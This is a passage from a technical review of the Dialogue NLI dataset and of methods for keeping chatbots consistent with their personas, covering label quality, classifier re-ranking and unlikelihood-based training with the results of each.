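ESIM, a classifier trained on unfiltered pairs, matched the label on 92.5% of the pairs where people had confirmed it. This is the best evidence that models can learn something useful from the dataset. Noisy training labels evidently didn't stop the classifier from learning the main pattern.

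The last column shows that ESIM gave the computed label to 75% of the pairs for which a majority of people did not. Some of those labels were presumably right, but if ESIM had learned only what people mean by these words, its labels should have differed from the program's more often. It had apparently also learned some of the program's mistakes. The 88.2% accuracy on the full test set therefore counts as correct some labels that people don't accept.

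One of the InferSent models was given only the hypothesis, without the premise. It scored 51.5% on confirmed pairs, well above the 35% for the most common label, so the hypothesis alone partly predicts the label. Sentences about jobs, for instance, often appear in contradictions. The problem is smaller than in SNLI, where Welleck and colleagues cite 69% for a similar test. But on the rejected pairs, the hypothesis-only model scored 74%, almost matching the 75% ESIM scored with both sentences, so the premise seems to have added very little to ESIM's accuracy there.

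The SNLI-trained classifier scored 47%, lower than the one that wasn't given the premise. This is surely partly because photo captions differ from chat. The definition of contradiction also matters, because a classifier that has learned to label two statements contradictory only when they can't both describe one scene would reasonably label many of the entity swaps neutral.

ESIM scored 99.7% when it was given the triples, and it did nearly as well on the pairs that people rejected. The program applied its rules consistently, so the errors must come from the triples or the rules, and a better classifier can't fix either.

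Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, tested methods that were not trained on Dialogue NLI. Their own method generates questions from one sentence, answers them from the other and compares the answers. It scored 74.5% on the confirmed pairs, and a newer classifier trained on SNLI scored 67.4%. They list these figures beside the 47% from Welleck and colleagues, but they made the task easier by accepting "contradiction" as an answer for neutral pairs. Always answering "contradiction" would then score 65%, only slightly less than the newer SNLI classifier.

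#### Where the classifier fails

ESIM's accuracy on the confirmed pairs varied with the rule that generated them. It was 96% for changed numbers. For pairs of an utterance and a persona sentence, it was 92% for entity swaps and 81% for relation swaps, though the 81% also covers neutral pairs from the rule for independent relations. The classifier labelled "canines make me shake with fear" and "i love dogs but hate cats" as entailment, and it missed the contradiction between eating only vegan food and "i eat ham". People find these examples easy. Pairs that set a like against a dislike make up a small part of the training contradictions, and these examples also require the classifier to connect different words for the same thing.

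Labelling neutral pairs as contradictions would make a chatbot reject harmless replies. ESIM, for example, found a contradiction between working as an engineer and not understanding football or baseball. These mistakes matter because most real pairs are neutral. In *MoCoRP*, Lee, Choi and Lee (2025) trained a more recent classifier on Dialogue NLI and ran it on the ConvAI2 conversations. It labelled 84% of the pairs, each a persona sentence and a reply, as neutral, whereas only about a third of Dialogue NLI's training pairs are neutral.

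ESIM mislabelled 3% of the confirmed pairs that involved a miscellaneous utterance. A chatbot with five persona sentences needs five comparisons per reply. If mistakes were independent, about 15% of replies that are neutral towards all five sentences would get at least one wrong label, though some of these labels would be entailment and do no harm.

### Later corrections to the triples

Researchers interested in the facts themselves have examined the triples more closely than those who use only the labels. *Getting To Know You* lists as a drawback that the dataset lacks a human-annotated triple for each utterance. Wang and colleagues removed triples with blank parts and vague relations such as "have" and "favourite". They also sorted the remaining sentences by whether they contained the triple's words. Slightly more than half lacked the subject or the object, so a reader had to infer it.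 For example, someone "in the 99th height percentile" gets the attribute "tall".

Their best model did poorly at reproducing these triples. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its triples were right with how many of the recorded ones it found, was 59 out of 100 when the words were in the sentence and 39 when they weren't. The low scores are partly due to the model, which was small by present standards. But they also counted a triple as correct only if all three parts matched the recorded one, and many sentences support more than one reasonable triple.

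Zhu and colleagues went further and corrected the triples, producing a dataset called PersonaExt. An expert in dialogue systems re-annotated 1,896 persona sentences by hand:

- 1,259 contained a negation or a zero,
- 235 had an unspecific relation for liking something, and
- 402 had another vague relation, such as "have" or "other", or none at all.

That is equivalent to 18% of the persona sentences Welleck and colleagues annotated. It isn't an error rate, because Zhu and colleagues searched for sentences likely to have problems, and many corrections only made a vague relation more precise. The number of relations grew from about 60 to 105.

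Negations matter most for contradiction labels. Zhu and colleagues found that Dialogue NLI put most negations, such as "never" and "don't have", under the relation "other". A sentence recorded that way can't be used in a relation swap, so the rules miss its contradiction with a sentence that asserts the opposite. This may be one reason the training set has so few direct denials.

Two more annotators then voted on the expert's corrections. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both supported 82.8% of the corrections, and at least one supported 89.4%. Zhu and colleagues kept the original triple for the remaining sentences, about 200, where neither annotator preferred the correction.

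They also reassigned facts to utterances more cautiously, requiring two different matching methods to agree, and automatically cleaned up 6,357 sentences where a triple contained details that the utterance didn't mention. Of these, 4,910 involved pronouns and 1,447 involved numbers. Two graduate students then scored 150 utterances, judging the object consistent with the utterance in 97% and the relation in 89%. The scores for the *Getting To Know You* data were 70% and 68%, but *Getting To Know You* had automatically assigned the triples to many more utterances, so those scores don't measure the quality of Dialogue NLI itself.

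DeLucia and colleagues chose PersonaExt for its improved annotations. PersonaExt corrects the triples but not the entailment, neutral and contradiction labels that Welleck and colleagues computed from the old triples. The original training files still contain those labels.

An audit of another dataset, FOLIO, gives some idea of how such errors spread. Each FOLIO example has premises, a conclusion, a label from the dataset's creators and a translation into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that the labels an automatic solver derived from the translations differed from the creators' labels 18% of the time, largely because of translation errors. The audit corrected 8.4% of the labels. FOLIO's creators had labelled the examples separately, so a bad translation didn't necessarily produce a bad label. A training pair in Dialogue NLI has only a label computed from its triples,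 so a mistake in either triple can make the label wrong.

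## Filtering replies with a contradiction classifier

Welleck and colleagues used the labels to filter a chatbot's replies without retraining it. Their chatbot was a key-value memory network, which scores existing utterances as possible replies and picks the highest-scoring one. It had performed best in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Persona-Chat. The ESIM classifier, trained on Dialogue NLI, compared every candidate reply with every persona sentence. Candidates that appeared to contradict the persona lost points and moved down the ranking.

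### The re-ranking formula

Number the candidates $u_1, u_2, \dots$ from the highest score down, and call their scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$. For candidate $u_i$ and persona sentence $p_j$, the classifier returns a label $y_{i,j}$. If the label is contradiction ($C$), the confidence $c_{i,j}$ is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the classifier gives to that label. Each candidate then gets a contradiction score $d_i$:

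$$d_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_{i,j} \neq C \text{ for every } p_j \\ \max_{j:\,y_{i,j}=C} c_{i,j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because the formula takes the maximum, a reply that fits four persona sentences and contradicts the fifth gets no credit for the four. The new ranking uses the adjusted scores

$$r_i = s_i - \lambda\, d_i\,(s_1 - s_k)$$

The term $s_1 - s_k$ is the gap between the best score and the $k$-th best, so the penalty grows with the spread of the chatbot's scores. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the filter, and $\lambda = 0$ turns it off. Welleck and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$. With $\lambda = 1$, if the classifier is certain that the top candidate is a contradiction, that candidate's score drops to exactly $s_k$, tying it with the candidate originally ranked $k$-th.

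Suppose a chatbot is playing the nurse from the invented conversation, whose persona includes "i love country music", and the other speaker asks about music. The chatbot has five candidate replies with invented scores, and $\lambda = 1$. Since $k = 5$, the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores is $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$.

| Candidate | Score | Contradiction score | New score | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
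| i hate country music. | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.22 | 3 |
| mostly country, especially johnny cash. | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| anything i can sing along to. | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| i don't really listen to music. | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.11 | 5 |
| i just got home from work. | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 4 |

The chatbot now gives the reply about Johnny Cash. With $\lambda = 0.2$, "i hate country music" would have scored 0.524 and stayed first.

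The paper gives a very similar real example, in which the persona included "i love country music". The chatbot's two highest-scoring candidates were a reply about not liking country (0.261) and "i hate country music . you ?" (0.203). The classifier marked both as contradictions, with confidences of 1.000 and 0.986, which are high enough to lower both scores to the original tenth-highest score or below.

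The filter checks replies only against the persona. Welleck and colleagues left comparison with the chatbot's earlier utterances to future work. If a chatbot said it was a lawyer and later said it was a doctor, the filter would catch the contradiction only if the persona mentioned a job.

### Haves, Likes and Attributes

To test the filter, Welleck and colleagues built three sets of cases where a contradiction was a likely mistake. The Haves set covers things like pets and family, Likes covers tastes, and Attributes covers what a person is like.

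Each case starts from a real utterance in the Persona-Chat validation set whose triple also belongs to one of the speaker's persona sentences. The chatbot sees the persona and the conversation up to that point, and ranks 31 candidates for the next utterance:

- the utterance the person actually wrote,
- 10 utterances with the same triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog),
- 10 utterances with a contradicting triple, such as (i, not_have, dog), and
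- 10 random utterances.

Three measures describe the top-ranked candidate. Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which it is the real utterance, Entail@1 the percentage in which it has the same triple as the real utterance, and Contradict@1 the percentage in which it is one of the ten contradictions. The real utterance evidently counts towards Entail@1 too, since the three percentages for each set total more than 100.

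| Test set | Hits@1 | Entail@1 | Contradict@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haves | 30.2 → 37.3 | 55.2 → 74.6 | 32.5 → 8.96 |
| Likes | 16.9 → 18.7 | 77.9 → 90.6 | 17.6 → 4.1 |
| Attributes | 35.2 → 36.4 | 87.5 → 88.6 | 8.0 → 5.7 |

The filter removed about three quarters of the contradictions in Haves and Likes. It also made the chatbot slightly better at finding the real utterance.

Without filtering, the chatbot did no better than chance at avoiding contradictions on Haves. It chose a contradiction 32.5% of the time, while picking blindly would give 32.3%, since 10 of the 31 candidates were contradictions. It had learned to avoid random utterances, though, choosing them in only about 12% of cases.

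The improvement on Attributes may be only two cases. All six Attributes percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 88. If the set has 88 cases, Contradict@1 fell from seven cases to five.

In *Will I Sound Like Me?*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) repeated the test with three later chatbots, on an evaluation set they describe as having 542 cases. These chatbots normally write their own replies, but here they ranked the 31 candidates by perplexity. Without a filter, they chose contradictions 42–47% of the time, clearly more often than chance. An NLI filter reduced this to 6–10%.

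Filtering sometimes replaced a contradiction with a random utterance. For Blender, the strongest of the three chatbots, Contradict@1 fell from 42.4 to 6.0, but the share of cases in which it chose a random utterance rose from 11.5% to 24.4%. In all three, random utterances replaced about a third of the removed contradictions. The formula penalises contradiction but doesn't reward entailment, so an irrelevant remark keeps its full score.

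### Circular evaluation

A problem with these results is that the test sets and the classifier's training labels come from the same collection of triples. The test could count a second favourite food as a contradiction, for example, and the classifier has learned to do the same. Ranking that reply lower improves Contradict@1 whether or not a person would see a conflict. ESIM learned some of the labelling program's mistakes as well as its sensible labels, so part of the gain may just be agreement with the labelling scheme. Some candidates also come from the Persona-Chat training set, so the classifier may have trained on those exact sentences.

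Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that if a metric needs only the input and the output, a system can use it to choose its output. They re-ranked German-to-English machine translations this way and beat the best competition entry by 38% on that metric. But outputs optimised for such metrics were often of average quality or worse when compared with human-written texts. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour, not to measure progress.

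Changing the metric doesn't necessarily help. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had a system produce 128 translations of each sentence and chose one with an automatic metric. Scores rose on that metric and on similar ones, but human raters found the chosen translations no better than the system's ordinary output. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this "metric interference" and also found that it spreads to related metrics. The gains may still be real, though. In one of their comparisons, scores on the metric used for choosing and on a quite different one changed in the same direction for about 63% of translations.

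Welleck and colleagues' test uses the triples to determine which candidates count as contradictions, so it is less circular than grading the filter with its own classifier. Nie and colleagues later used the same classifier to re-rank a chatbot's replies and to grade the results, and its scores showed a much larger improvement than human judges found.

Kim and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they also developed a method that needs no NLI labels. As the chatbot writes, their method imagines a listener trying to guess which of several personas the speaker has, and favours words that would help the listener guess correctly. This is how the two methods compare on the 31-candidate test:

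| Chatbot | Measure | Unchanged | Imagined listener | NLI filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlSeq2Seq | Contradict@1 | 46.3 | 24.5 | 8.1 |
| | Hits@1 | 7.9 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| TransferTransfo | Contradict@1 | 46.5 | 19.7 | 9.8 |
| | Hits@1 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| Blender | Contradict@1 | 42.4 | 19.6 | 6.0 |
| | Hits@1 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 24.9 |

The imagined listener roughly halves the contradictions without a contradiction classifier, so the test must measure something besides agreement with the labelling scheme. The NLI filter does far better than the imagined listener on Contradict@1 but about equally well at finding the real utterance. This could be because the filter shares its labels with the test or because it targets contradictions directly, and these numbers can't show which.

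### The human study

Human judges avoid the circularity because they don't know the triples. Welleck and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with the key-value memory network, and collected 100 conversations with the filter and 100 without it. The person and the chatbot each received a random persona and talked for at least five or six turns. Afterwards the person saw the chatbot's persona and rated from 1 to 5 how well the chatbot had represented it. They also marked which of the chatbot's utterances were consistent with its persona, and which contradicted the persona or something the chatbot had said earlier.

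Some people are harsher judges than others, so the paper also reports calibrated scores, using a method from Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*. For contradictions, the method assumes that annotator $j$ marks the utterance of chatbot $i$ at turn $k$ with probability

$$\text{sigmoid}(M_i + A_j + T_k)$$

where $M_i$ is the chatbot's underlying tendency to contradict itself or its persona, $A_j$ is the annotator's readiness to mark contradictions, and $T_k$ allows for chatbots getting worse as a conversation goes on. The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. The method estimates all three quantities from the marks and reports the average of $\text{sigmoid}(M_i)$, which leaves out the effects of annotator and turn.

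Calibration can change a conclusion. In Kulikov and colleagues' own study of ways to search for a reply, one method led another by 2.80 to 2.67 on raw scores but trailed very slightly, 2.67 to 2.70, after calibration.

| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score, raw | 2.11 ± 1.12 | 2.34 ± 1.21 |
| Overall score, calibrated | 2.21 ± 0.26 | 2.38 ± 0.26 |
| Consistent utterances, raw | 0.24 | 0.28 |
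| Consistent utterances, calibrated | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Contradicting utterances, raw | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Contradicting utterances, calibrated | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |

Every measure improved, but the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. The contradiction rate fell by 36% in the calibrated scores but by only 17% in the raw marks, so more than half of the calibrated drop of nine percentage points comes from the statistical adjustment.

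The ± figures are standard deviations, and for the calibrated scores they describe how uncertain the estimate is. If the errors in the two calibrated contradiction rates are independent, the difference of 0.09 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.06^2} = 0.10$. That makes it roughly 80% likely that the filter reduced contradictions at all, which is encouraging but well short of the usual standards of proof. The true figure could be higher, because both estimates depend on the same model of annotator bias and their errors may partly cancel. The overall score is weaker evidence, with a calibrated difference of 0.17 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. (The raw ± figures are much larger because they describe how widely individual ratings varied, so the smaller calibrated ones don't mean that calibration made the study more precise.)

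The human study therefore supports the direction of the automatic results much better than their size. The contradiction rate fell by 17% or 36% here, compared with about 75% on Haves and Likes. Circularity may not explain the whole difference. Each example in the test sets includes ten contradictions, so a filter has unusually many to remove. The human judges also counted contradictions of earlier utterances, which the filter never checked.

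### Only the candidates on offer

This kind of filter needs at least one good candidate. The candidate lists in all three test sets include the real utterance and ten others with the same triple, so they don't test what happens when there are no good candidates. If every candidate has the same contradiction score, the formula penalizes them all equally and their order doesn't change, so the chatbot still gives its original contradictory reply.

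Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, measured how often this would happen to chatbots that write their own candidates. They asked each chatbot yes-or-no questions about something it had supposedly just said. For example, after "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", the user asks "Aren't you in South Carolina?", and a consistent chatbot should answer no. Each chatbot produced its ten most probable replies using beam search, which builds several likely replies in parallel, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply meant yes or no.

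For questions that needed a denial, all ten replies from the largest Blender model were contradictory 23% of the time. Even the best chatbot in the comparison produced no consistent reply in about 8% of cases. Filtering with a perfect contradiction classifier couldn't have helped in any of these cases.

Generating more candidate replies, or more varied ones, makes it more likely that at least one is consistent. But it can also produce more contradictions, which gives the classifier more chances to miss one. When Sato and colleagues had Blender draw ten replies at random from its probabilities, over 99% of the lists contained a consistent reply, but on average only 46% of the replies on those lists were consistent, compared with 74% under beam search.

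The filter also leaves the chatbot's own probabilities unchanged, so the same contradiction will be just as likely next time. Kim and colleagues found that the words responsible for contradictions had an average perplexity of 107, against 280 for the corresponding words in the real utterances. In one case the persona described a blonde girl with short hair. The word "blonde" in the real utterance had a perplexity of 462, while "brown", in a contradictory reply that the chatbot ranked higher, had 17. That reply had just asked about hair colour, which makes any colour word more likely, but the persona should have made "blonde" more likely than "brown".

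The classifier has to run every time the chatbot replies. With 31 candidate replies and five persona sentences, each turn requires 155 comparisons. Welleck and colleagues suggested building information about contradictions into the chatbot itself as a next step.

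## Training a model to make contradictions unlikely

Li and colleagues converted the labelled pairs in Dialogue NLI into training examples for a chatbot. They trained it to imitate the entailing and neutral sentences and avoid the contradicting ones. This training changes the probabilities the chatbot assigns to replies, so it doesn't need a classifier when it replies.

### The unlikelihood loss

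The ordinary training loss can only ask for a reply to become more probable, so Li and colleagues needed a second loss for the replies to avoid. They borrowed one from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, who had designed it to stop language models repeating themselves. (When a model always picked its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.) For a conversation $x$ and a contradicting reply $y^-$ with $T$ tokens, the unlikelihood loss is

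$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\left(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right)$$

The only change from the likelihood loss is that $1-p$ replaces $p$. It is the probability that the model writes anything other than the unwanted token at that point. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds $-\ln(0.1) \approx 2.30$ to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.1 adds only $-\ln(0.9) \approx 0.11$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

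$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ is the maximum likelihood loss on the replies to imitate, and $\alpha$ sets how much the replies to avoid count.

Take the speaker who has mentioned walking the dogs, and suppose the training data now include "i have no dogs" as a reply to avoid. With invented probabilities, the penalties are:

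| Token | Probability | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| have | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| no | 1/16 | 0.06 |
| dogs | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The total is about 1.74. The word that makes the reply a contradiction, "no", has the smallest penalty because the model already assigned it a fairly low probability. The label covers the whole sentence, so the loss does not depend on which word causes the contradiction.

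A little calculus shows what a training step does. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If $a_c$ is the score of the unwanted token, $p_c$ its probability, and $a_i$ and $p_i$ the same for any other token, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial a_c} = p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial a_i} = -\frac{p_c\, p_i}{1-p_c}$$

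Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so the unwanted token's score goes down. The derivative for that token equals its probability, so the updates shrink as the token becomes less likely. A cruder method would minimise $\log p_c$ directly. The derivative would then be $1-p_c$, which grows as the token becomes less likely, and the loss would have no lower limit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of a limit as one reason such objectives are hard to analyse.

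The other tokens' scores go up, most of all for those that were already likely. In the example, penalising "no" raises the score of "two", but also of any other likely word, which could include "zero". The model is trained on both kinds of example because the likelihood loss specifies a better reply and the unlikelihood loss doesn't.

### From labelled pairs to replies

Li and colleagues started with a chatbot, mid-sized for its time, that had learned to write comments from about 2.2 billion Reddit examples. They then trained it further in two set-ups.

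In the two-utterance version of the task, the first sentence of a Dialogue NLI pair is the whole conversation so far, and the second is the reply. For example, "i can't stand dogs" is a reply to avoid after "i love dogs". The training set had about 200,000 entailing replies, 110,000 neutral ones and 110,000 contradictions. The main Dialogue NLI training set has only half as many entailing pairs, so the conversion must have added some, perhaps from the separate files of utterance pairs.

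**Full dialogue.** A chatbot normally receives a persona and several turns of conversation, so Li and colleagues also put the pairs back into Persona-Chat. For a pair $(s_1, s_2)$, they looked for a conversation in which the speaker's persona or one of the speaker's earlier turns had the same triple as $s_1$. They then used $s_2$ as the next utterance and kept the pair's label.

In the invented conversation between the nurse and the bus driver, the nurse's persona includes "i love country music". Suppose Dialogue NLI labels "country is my favorite music" and "i never listen to country" as a contradiction, and the first sentence has the same triple as the nurse's sentence. The conversation up to the driver's question about music then becomes a training example, with "i never listen to country" as a reply the model should not give.

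The match depends only on the triple, so the new reply may not answer the previous message. For example, the same contradiction could follow the driver's question about the weekend. Some of the replies to avoid will therefore be irrelevant as well as contradictory, and some of the replies to imitate will also be irrelevant.

### Results

For each test case, Li and colleagues gave the model one acceptable reply and one contradiction, and counted how often the acceptable reply had the lower perplexity. A coin toss would score 50%. The table shows the chatbot with ordinary training and then with unlikelihood training:

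| | Two utterances | Full dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Acceptable reply beats contradiction* | | |
| Entailing, from the same dialogue | 72% → 96% | not tested |
| Entailing, shares only the triple | 41% → 85% | 66.5% → 89.0% |
| Neutral | 18% → 78% | 36.8% → 69.8% |
| *Perplexity* | | |
| Entailing, from the same dialogue | 8.5 → 9.1 | not tested |
| Entailing, shares only the triple | 17.5 → 26.6 | 23.3 → 21.5 |
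| Neutral | 36.7 → 39.4 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| Contradicting | 12.5 → 248.9 | 35.9 → 63.5 |
| Ordinary conversation (ConvAI2) | 11.4 → 11.9 | 11.4 → 11.8 |

The ordinary chatbot assigned a higher probability to the contradiction than to a neutral reply 82% of the time, largely because contradictions repeat so many of the speaker's words. Unlikelihood training reduced that to 22% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

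Perplexity is measured per token, so an increase from 12.5 to 248.9 compounds over the length of a reply. A five-token contradiction with those perplexities would become about three million times less probable. But perplexities varied widely around the average, since in 22% of the comparisons with a neutral reply, the contradiction was still more probable.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the model learned more than which sentences tend to be contradictions. It was reasonable to suspect that it had learned only this, because a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair did fairly well on Dialogue NLI. In the example, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 after a speaker said they did not like running, and 3.1 after the speaker said they did. The perplexity of "I despise running" was 9.4 in the first case and 247.1 in the second. With ordinary training, the perplexity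 of "I love running" was about 26 in both cases.

The effect was weaker in a second example. One speaker had spent 12 years working in real estate, and the contradicting reply repeated the speaker's sentence with "fifteen" instead of 12. Its perplexity rose only from 3.1 to 17.6, so the model could still predict this near-copy much more easily than a typical neutral reply.

Full dialogues are a more relevant test for a chatbot than two utterances, and a harder one, because the sentence that the reply contradicts is somewhere among the persona sentences and earlier turns. The improvement on neutral replies was 33 percentage points in full dialogues, compared with 60 for two utterances. (The starting figure for full dialogues is 37.4% in the paper's text but 36.8% in its table.) The perplexity of contradictions less than doubled, and the model still assigned the contradiction a higher probability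 than the neutral reply 30% of the time.

### No one checked what the chatbot said

Nie and colleagues call this work a preliminary study because it reports perplexities but doesn't measure how often the trained chatbot contradicts itself. Li and colleagues ran human evaluations only for their paper's other uses of the unlikelihood loss, which reduced repetition and the overuse of common words.

The tests leave a serious gap. They measure how low a probability the model assigns to contradictions that somebody else wrote, but a chatbot writing its own replies can contradict its persona in many other ways, which the training might not have affected. As with filtering, the same doubtful labels are used for both training and testing, so the tests wouldn't show whether the chatbot had also learned to avoid harmless replies.

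There is now a better test, although it doesn't use Dialogue NLI. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, trained versions of a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot on DECODE, the dataset of deliberately written contradictions. They had each version write replies to DECODE conversations, and a separately trained classifier judged whether the replies were contradictory. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, used the same test and included unlikelihood training:

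| Method | Replies judged free of contradiction | Word overlap with human replies (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Re-ranking with a classifier | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 96.5% | 18.4 |

Unlikelihood training cut the share of contradictory replies a chatbot wrote from 20.7% to 7.7%, without reducing overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation. It also did better than re-ranking.

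This partly answers Nie and colleagues, but it supports the loss more than the Dialogue NLI labels. DECODE's hand-written contradictions are better examples of what not to say than sentences a program matched by triple. The judge was a classifier, too, and we saw with filtering that improvements can look bigger when a classifier measures them than when people do.

### Harmless words get punished too

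Most words in a contradictory response don't cause the contradiction. Shea and Yu object that unlikelihood training penalizes every word, which they say can lead to "incoherent responses and uninterpretable behaviors". They cite *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020), which mentions the risk of uninterpretable behaviour in passing but doesn't test it.

The concern is sound in principle. Imagine a conversation for which the training data contain equal numbers of good and contradicting replies, and every one of them starts with "i". If $p$ is the model's probability for "i", the average loss on that word is proportional to

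$$-\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the model would learn to start with "i" only half the time, even though all the good replies start that way. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it would do so 91% of the time. A word that occurs only in the contradictions, such as "no", has nothing to hold it up, and its probability goes towards zero for any positive $\alpha$. The good examples therefore protect harmless words to a large extent, but not completely.

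Li and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest side effect. In the two-utterance test, the perplexity of entailing replies that shared only the triple rose from 17.5 to 26.6, although the training set had about 105,000 such replies for the model to imitate. The perplexity of such replies fell slightly in full dialogues. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose by about 4% in both set-ups. Adolphs and colleagues found no drop in word overlap, though this crude measure might miss an odd reply.

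Other researchers have tried to aim the penalty better. Adolphs and colleagues' CRINGE loss compares each unwanted token with an alternative, which it draws from the tokens the model currently finds most likely. If the unwanted token has the score $s^-$ and the alternative has the score $s^+$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\right)$$

After "i have", for example, the unwanted token might be "no" and the alternative "two". The loss is 0.69 when their scores are equal and shrinks as the score of "two" rises above that of "no". This shifts probability from the unwanted token to a specific alternative, but it still penalises harmless words, since at the start of the reply the loss would lower the score of "i" relative to a word like "my". The method also relies on the model to propose a good alternative, which Adolphs and colleagues list as a limitation.

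DIRECTOR instead trains the model both to predict the next token as usual and to estimate whether each possible token belongs in an acceptable reply. The model multiplies the two estimates when it writes. A researcher can adjust the strength of the second estimate, or switch it off, without retraining the model.

The original loss is still in use. In 2026, Mu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, applied it to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, choosing those to which the model assigned the highest probability. They kept $\alpha$ small because large values could destabilise training. A long solution that ends in the wrong answer may contain many correct steps, so penalising harmless tokens should be a bigger problem here than in a five-word reply. At this stage, the average score across six benchmarks was 25.6% with the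 penalty and 26.2% without it for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 37.0% with it and 38.8% without it for one with 7 billion. The penalty was also meant to keep the model's solutions varied, in preparation for further training.

Wang and colleagues consider unlikelihood training an early form of negative learning, their term for any training that lowers the probability of selected outputs. Negative learning is now common in large language models, for instance to remove private information or to teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

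### Entailing and neutral replies count the same

Shea and Yu also object that the method doesn't distinguish replies that express the persona from replies that merely don't conflict with it. Both go into the set of replies to imitate, so a chatbot could satisfy this training by never saying anything about itself.

This objection seems less worrying than it sounds. Most replies in a normal conversation are neutral towards most of the persona, and it would be tiresome if a nurse mentioned nursing in every message. The model also assigns the two kinds of reply different probabilities. After training on two utterances, entailing replies from the same dialogue had a perplexity of 9.1, compared with 39.4 for neutral ones. The objection does hold for someone who wants a chatbot to show its persona more often, and a reward that separates entailment from neutrality is a more natural choice for that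 goal.

### BoB: learning from sentences outside dialogue

Li and colleagues' method depends on Dialogue NLI, and therefore on the facts that come up in Persona-Chat. *BoB* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead applies the unlikelihood loss to MultiNLI, which has far more varied sentences but few that resemble a persona and a reply.

Their model's name stands for "BERT over BERT", after BERT, a widely used language model from Google that they used to initialise all three of its parts:

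- An encoder reads the persona and the other speaker's message.
- The first decoder uses the encoder's output to produce a draft reply, in the form of lists of numbers rather than finished text.
- The second decoder takes the draft and the persona, and produces the final reply.

The second decoder doesn't receive the other speaker's message directly, so it can be trained for consistency on just a persona and a reply, without a conversation. Song and colleagues could therefore use an NLI premise as the persona and its hypothesis as the reply. They used about 130,600 entailing pairs as examples to imitate and about the same number of contradictions as examples to avoid. They left out neutral pairs, so Shea and Yu's objection about neutral replies doesn't apply to this part of the training.

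The loss for these pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the likelihood loss on the entailing pairs and $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ the unlikelihood loss on the contradictions. With $\beta = 0.1$, avoiding contradictions gets nine times the weight of imitating entailments. Song and colleagues add this to the ordinary likelihood losses of both decoders on Persona-Chat.

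Song and colleagues used Dialogue NLI only for evaluation. They measured perplexity on the dataset's entailing and contradicting replies, and trained a classifier on the dataset to compute an automatic consistency score, the C score. The score adds one for each persona sentence a reply entails and subtracts one for each one it contradicts (the published figures are apparently per 100 replies). Five professional annotators also judged 100 replies from each model, giving 1 for a reply that was consistent with the persona and related to it, 0 for an irrelevant reply and −1 for a contradiction.

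| Model | Perplexity, entailing | Perplexity, contradicting | Difference | C score | Human consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost in Conversation | 13.7 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 14.12 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 12.0 | 20.2 | 8.2 | 15.88 | 0.47 |
| BoB without unlikelihood | – | – | 7.8 | – | 0.48 |
| BoB | 7.3 | 83.4 | 76.1 | 17.18 | 0.60 |

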